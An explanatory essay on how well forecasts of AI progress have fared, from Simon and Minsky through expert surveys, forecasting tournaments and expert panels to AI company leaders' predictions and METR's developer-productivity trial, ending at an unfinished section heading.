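Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, made some of the best-known predictions of this kind. In a 1957 talk, Simon said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He and his colleague Allen Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem in that time, but AI systems did not do so until the 2020s. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

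Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. His adoption forecast was therefore fairly modest, but his capability forecast was still badly wrong in 1980.

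The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation is probably not genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article claimed that a robot could explore the moon alone, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the quotation as Minsky's.

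In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970, he had pushed his estimate back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Many of these forecasts came from what a 1982 article in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy," in which researchers assumed that a simple program that worked would lead to a practical, intelligent machine. Programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. When Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in 1974, it was growing very rapidly, but he recalled that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

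Many scientists at the time did not share this optimism. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, asked how long that would take. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20–50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

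Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level AI was concentrated between 1956 and about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year. If Muehlhauser is right, his conclusion weakens the common argument that today's AI forecasts must be too early because the field's forecasts always have been. He based it on his reading of several histories of AI and a search for forecasts that he calls non-systematic.

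In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

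Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from this collection. In a later version with 65 forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The apparent agreement on about twenty years may partly reflect personal connections among the forecasters.

### Who pays for a missed date

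Predicting early dates helps people raise money. Patrick Winston, who ran the laboratory that Hillis visited, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, he and other AI researchers "found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is one participant's recollection, but the admission went against his field's interest.

The reward for an optimistic forecast comes immediately, but a miss becomes obvious only years later, when the forecaster may have moved on. By 2020, Urmson had left Google and was running another self-driving company. In February 2026 investors put $16 billion into Waymo, which said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. Hong notes that Waymo then served six metropolitan areas, and that by the end of October it operated in 15 cities, none of them abroad. That month it borrowed another $5 billion. The investors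 may well be right, since a large enough market is worth having even a few years late. But they therefore have little reason to punish a company for missing a date, and the leaders of today's AI companies also give dates while raising money.

Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics were less motivated to write one. The published record may therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

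When early AI forecasts failed, the failure mostly hurt people who hadn't made them. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports led funders to cut off whole fields, including researchers who had promised nothing. In 1984, near the height of the expert-systems boom, senior AI scientists held a panel to warn younger colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to similar cuts. The moderator, Drew McDermott, called such a collapse an "AI Winter".

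## How forecasters of AI progress have done

Simon, Minsky and most other early AI forecasters gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can measure how overconfident they were. Since 2016, several groups have asked hundreds of people precise questions about AI and collected their answers as probabilities or ranges. Many of those questions have now been resolved, and on most of them AI did better than the forecasters expected, whereas the field's founders had expected progress too soon.

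### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, asking people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The best-known question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the 2023 answers into a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 50% date for every occupation, rather than every task, was 2116, although an occupation is presumably just a bundle of tasks.

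The form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance, and the result was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the result was 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the tasks and occupations questions, took medians instead of averages, and got 2073 from the same survey. Since the date moved by decades with the wording and the method of analysis, it probably doesn't reflect a settled opinion.

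The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, which are easier to score. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander compared these forecasts with what had happened in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

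The 2022 researchers did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than they expected and none that arrived later. No milestone could have been late by 2023, because the earliest date the researchers had given for any of them was 2024. The early arrivals are better evidence, because the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. A well-calibrated group would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

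AI had met some of the nine milestones before the survey began. A poker program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that people asked when AI will reach a milestone pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. In 2016 the researchers put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, and in 2022 they gave similar numbers again. Over those six years, the expected date of the typical milestone moved three years later. The habit didn't hurt the 2016 forecasts because the medium tasks really were about six years away.

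The researchers had noticed that their field was speeding up. In the 2016 survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 65% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and most of the 2023 respondents said the same about their own area. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI. If so, the forecast dates should have been too early, but since 2022 most of the known errors have been dates that were too late.

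### Forecasting contests

Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, and the score was 50%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the score was 68%. They were slightly too optimistic about one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering.

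The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered much more than AI. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and some superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and 38 of these now have outcomes, which the organisers scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

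In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, or squared errors, were 0.95 and 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. On MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

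The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

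Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that medians beat the no-change algorithm and none that they beat the one that continued the trend. Taking a median cancels errors that people make in different directions, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the low forecasts for AI.

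Alexander cites a similar comparison from Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts by thousands of people. Its forecasts beat a simple formula for guessing from past frequency, but by less on 56 AI questions (0.88 on the scale used) than on all 1,373 questions (1.25). AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

### Forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought machines would be better than people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI helped score the results.

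| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
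| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median benchmark forecasts were good, especially for a year in which every score rose by more than 25 points or nearly doubled. The FrontierMath median was close partly because of when people answered. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then. People who answered later knew about the jump and raised the median.

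The respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are only weak evidence of the respondents' forecasting skill, but the increase in the weapons rating did surprise them.

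Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' actual total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many people who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated one explains little of the error. Some of the world's most bullish forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

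People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel for AI forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

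*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared an expert panel's forecasts with outcomes. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more by then. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and made higher forecasts than most, but he expected a score of 32% at the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early.

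The panel underestimated AI progress again in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. Experts expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that the set had only fifteen problems. The best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five. That is a good reason to be cautious about small benchmarks, since one extra problem on this set adds almost seven points, but the score still came about five years earlier than the panel expected.

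In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it on software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

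Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That month, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two shorter estimates of the current doubling time, four months and four and a half months, which would have meant 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. The panel seems to have looked at the same data and expected growth to slow.

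In the same survey, the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Since the first survey, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose more but was still slightly below the experts'.

The median expert now gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires an affordable system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their occupation at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

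Asking experts what panellists will agree on caused trouble in an earlier question. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would say in December 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who is sure that 23% will say so should answer 23%, even if they see no chance of "rapid" being chosen by a majority. Critics pointed this out, and the institute reworded the result. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, and turning it into a probability would require knowing how sure the experts were.

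### The mathematics case

Forecasters made their largest recorded error in mathematics, on a question that several groups had asked. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind in 27 years, or about 2050, later than any of the other 38 tasks. They expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years sooner. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, Todd reports, the median was about 2054, so the expected date had moved later by about as much time as had passed between the surveys, or more. Alexander had found the same pattern in the earlier surveys.

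The panel was less pessimistic. In 2025 its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of them gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

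In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with consequences for several other central questions in analysis. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem and perhaps the most famous question in mathematics, was also proved with AI.

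The panel's 10% forecast is easier to defend than the survey's median of 2054, because one event can't show that a 10% forecast was badly calibrated. The survey's median was about 28 years too late. The survey also predicted that AI would master the hardest mathematics later than household wiring. This fits Alexander's finding that the order in which researchers expected milestones was only weakly correlated, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the order in which they were reached.

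*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave it a 1% chance. They were right, but fourteen months after the deadline the answer would have been yes. When the underlying ability is improving quickly, a record of correct sceptical forecasts on such a question is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

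In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now accept each such result and name a new test. But he is relying on his memory of what colleagues would have said, and he wrote no forecast down at the time. The surveys are better evidence because researchers gave their dates in advance, and they answered "not for decades".

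### What the written reasons show

The clearest evidence on why forecasts missed comes from the explanations a few dozen people gave for their answers in the AI Digest survey, and from Todd's review of his own mistakes. Both sources are smaller than the panel's first three surveys, in which panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

Underestimating steady growth is the most common error in both sets of forecasts. Some respondents forecasting Cybench scores said that the benchmark was hard but did not look at how fast scores were rising. Todd did look at the trend, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The new rate continued, so these forecasts were too low. The International Energy Agency made a cruder version of this mistake with solar panels.

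Todd also found that he had been reading scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but on the log-odds scale it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 19%. This scale uses the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score. Steady progress appears as a straight line on the log-odds scale, while the raw score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Continuing that trend at the same log-odds rate gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%, while a straight line through the raw scores gives about 70%. But if the forecaster starts from o3's 24%, also in December 2024, the log-odds method gives only 55%. As with solar installations, the starting point matters as much as the method, and a forecaster in 2025 had no rule for choosing the right starting point.

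In other errors, as in Rutherford's, an expert rules out one route and overlooks the rest. On weapons, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new biological threat, and they were apparently right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's criterion by giving real help to people with only basic training, and that was why OpenAI's rating rose. In mathematics, Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, or models crossed it quickly.

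There is little sign of the replacement effect, though some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and so forecast lower scores than the companies published. The forecasts of hydrogen, carbon capture and public concern went wrong for the same reason as forecasts of nuclear power. They left out the slow steps between a technology working and the world responding to it.

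### Benchmarks resolve first

These results come disproportionately from questions about benchmarks, which are cheap to run and give a score within months. Five of the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey were about benchmarks, as were three of the five panel forecasts that Todd could check against his own. The panel's questions about jobs, drug discovery and driverless taxis mostly cover periods ending in 2030 or 2040.

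Timing adds a second distortion. If someone predicts a benchmark score of 75% by 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 immediately shows that the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. The panel's median expert expects that in 2030 AI will assist 18% of American work hours and driverless cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. If those forecasts are too high, nobody will know until then. Any tally made before the deadlines will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final record.

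Neither distortion explains all the errors. In the 2022 tournament, the climate forecasts had reached their deadlines and were too optimistic, while the AI forecasts were too pessimistic. Questions about use have also produced some underestimates. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted 5.7%. However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. He thinks company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic.

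The value of accurate benchmark forecasts depends on whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to be far away. Epoch AI gives the example of the researcher Ege Erdil, who had argued that human-level AI would take several more decades.

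The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to hold a similar view, that models were becoming impressive faster than they were becoming useful. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off explosive progress and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

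The forecasters who had done best so far changed their forecasts even more. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has since changed its dates several times. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's whole human research staff before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this was likely to happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They had just learned of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

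A median that moves by more than a year in three months was never very certain, and more news could move it back. But the group's forecast and Erdil's are both about similar events within the next two years, so people will be able to score them long before they can score the panel's answers about 2040.

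## How AI companies have judged their own technology

AI companies test their models months before anyone outside can use them, so their leaders should be able to forecast progress better than a survey panel. They also use those forecasts to raise money, hire researchers and lobby governments. Most have no older product to protect, so their incentives are the reverse of those at Kodak, where managers avoided talking about the decline of film. Google, which invented much of the technology, is the main exception because it earns most of its money from a product that the technology might replace.

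### The chatbot Google held back

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that underlies modern large language models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the team had been trying to improve translation, and that Google soon used the transformer in its search engine to interpret queries and web pages.

Google also had a chatbot. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, an engineer named Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 paper under the name Meena. The team wanted to release it, at least in the limited way that OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

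Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, then joined the project, which became LaMDA. He and De Freitas pressed to demonstrate it publicly and add it to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Executives allowed experiments but no public release, and the two left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company. In May 2022, Google let outsiders try a tightly restricted version of LaMDA.

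OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto new AI products, as Grant and Metz reported that December. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its products went on to make embarrassing mistakes, including search answers that told people to eat glue and rocks. But in November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, and two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

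### Lost advertising or caution

Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an advert, so the replacement effect gave Google a strong motive to delay releasing one. Its executives give other reasons. Jeff Dean, then head of research, told staff that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a startup, in remarks quoted by Slashdot. Pichai says the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release.

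Google also kept LaMDA out of Assistant, where it probably had much less advertising to lose, which suggests that its caution was sincere. OpenAI, which had no advertising business, also held back GPT-2 at first, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Google's later mistakes show that its managers had worried about real faults.

On the other side, current and former employees said executives feared for the search business as well as Google's reputation. Google also moved quickly once a rival had launched. Its chatbot can't have become much safer in ten weeks, but by then Google could lose search users whether or not it released one, and Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption argument predicts a quick response in that situation. However, ChatGPT had shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's errors, so the timing also fits concern about reputation.

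The two motives are hard to separate because a company's reputation matters more when it has a successful product. A startup loses little if its demo gives a wrong answer, but the same mistake by Google might make people doubt its search results. Pichai has said Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. Nobody can check that, and managers had been refusing to launch one since about 2020.

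Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google had "underinvested" after the transformer paper and had not taken the invention seriously enough to scale up its computing. This looks like a real misjudgement of how much better larger models would be, because Google could have trained one in private without embarrassing itself or losing advertising clicks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, suspects that OpenAI saw a signal Google missed, because each new model improved more at writing code than at conversation, and OpenAI was working with the code-hosting site GitHub.

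Delay hurt Google much less than it hurt Kodak. Kodak's skill with film was of little use in making digital cameras, whereas Google already had the huge data centres, specialised chips and experienced researchers that language models need.

### Leaders' dates and what happened

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of those as missed, including three by the heads of AI companies. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general, and the individual cases are more informative.

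In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) that week repeated the twelve-month forecast without the "may".

If Amodei meant all code everywhere, he was badly wrong. A study in *Science* found that AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that Americans put on GitHub (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged the forecast more generously in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, treating it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared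 codebase. A minority of teams were near 90%.

By then Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant all the company's code, he replied "on many teams". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share of its code written by AI at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even on the generous reading, the forecast was months late, but the change it described was real and very fast. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the blog Daring Fireball, concluded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", though its writer had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it a year later.

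One miss like this is weak evidence of bad judgement. Redwood read Amodei's statement as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. Even a sceptic who was certain of a miss would have given the actual outcome less than three times that probability.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The ledger marks this as missed. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), an anonymous web page, gives it four out of ten and calls it early rather than wrong. Agents that could write software went on sale in 2025, so Altman was right about the capability. His forecast about companies' output depended on adoption, and it failed, though the word "might" makes it impossible to score strictly.

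Elon Musk has pushed back his AI predictions as the dates approached. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, another anonymous list, records Musk predicting in December 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2025, and in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By November 2024 he had moved the date for AGI to 2026. Later he gave Grok 5, his company's next major model, a 10% chance of reaching it. He had made similar predictions about driverless cars, repeatedly saying that full autonomy was a year or two away.

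### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it met its most specific goal on time. In October 2025, Altman said the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a far more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

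Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Much of the evidence concerned how heavily staff used the agents, which worked 3.1 days for every day a human researcher worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace.

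The success rates are more useful. They generally rose between January and July, according to an automated classifier, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need supervision too, so the company's claim is defensible. But a stricter judge could have rejected it, and OpenAI would have had more trouble disputing the result if someone else had written the test before October 2025.

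### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Company leaders rely partly on what their engineers tell them, and engineers can be wrong about how much AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

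The developers forecast how much time AI would save and estimated afterwards how much it had saved. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The table restates all the answers, and the results of a later trial, in terms of a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
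|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | |
| Measured, February–June 2025 | 119 | 102–139 |
| Later trial, returning developers | 82 | 62–109 |
| Later trial, new developers | 96 | 85–109 |

Right after finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor most of them worked in during the trial. They also knew their projects extremely well, and those projects were large with strict standards, so the slowdown may not apply to beginners or new software.

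METR (2026) began the later trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both groups appeared to work faster with AI, though each group's confidence interval includes no effect. By then many developers disliked working without AI so much that the trial became unreliable. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore missed some of the largest gains, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably greater than the trial measured.

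The 19% slowdown no longer describes AI tools, but the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because companies also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's research as one reason.

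When judging the risks of its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### The case for trusting insiders

Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts over the past 18 months were mostly too optimistic, and their errors were small. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

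Access to unreleased work probably helped. In March 2025, outsiders could see only that Anthropic had launched a coding tool, Claude Code, a few weeks earlier. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, told Nolan that it "immediately took off" when Anthropic staff began trying it.

But inside knowledge was not enough for Google, whose staff could talk to LaMDA long before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI also seems to have been surprised by the demand for ChatGPT, whose release the investor Elad Gil described on Cheeky Pint as "a little bit of a buried launch". People who see a model early learn what it can do, but much less about how many people will want it. Access is not essential either, since the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, one of the most accurate forecasts, from outside the companies. Progress also happened to be fast in the period Todd reviewed. If it had been slower, the same optimistic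 leaders might have looked like the worst forecasters.

It is also unclear how to apply Todd's rule to longer forecasts. When Altman announced OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the deadline was 29 months away. If developments typically take one to three times as long as leaders forecast, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. If they typically arrive up to a year late, it would arrive by March 2029. The record consists mostly of short forecasts, so it can't show which reading is right.

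### Honest mistakes and useful exaggerations

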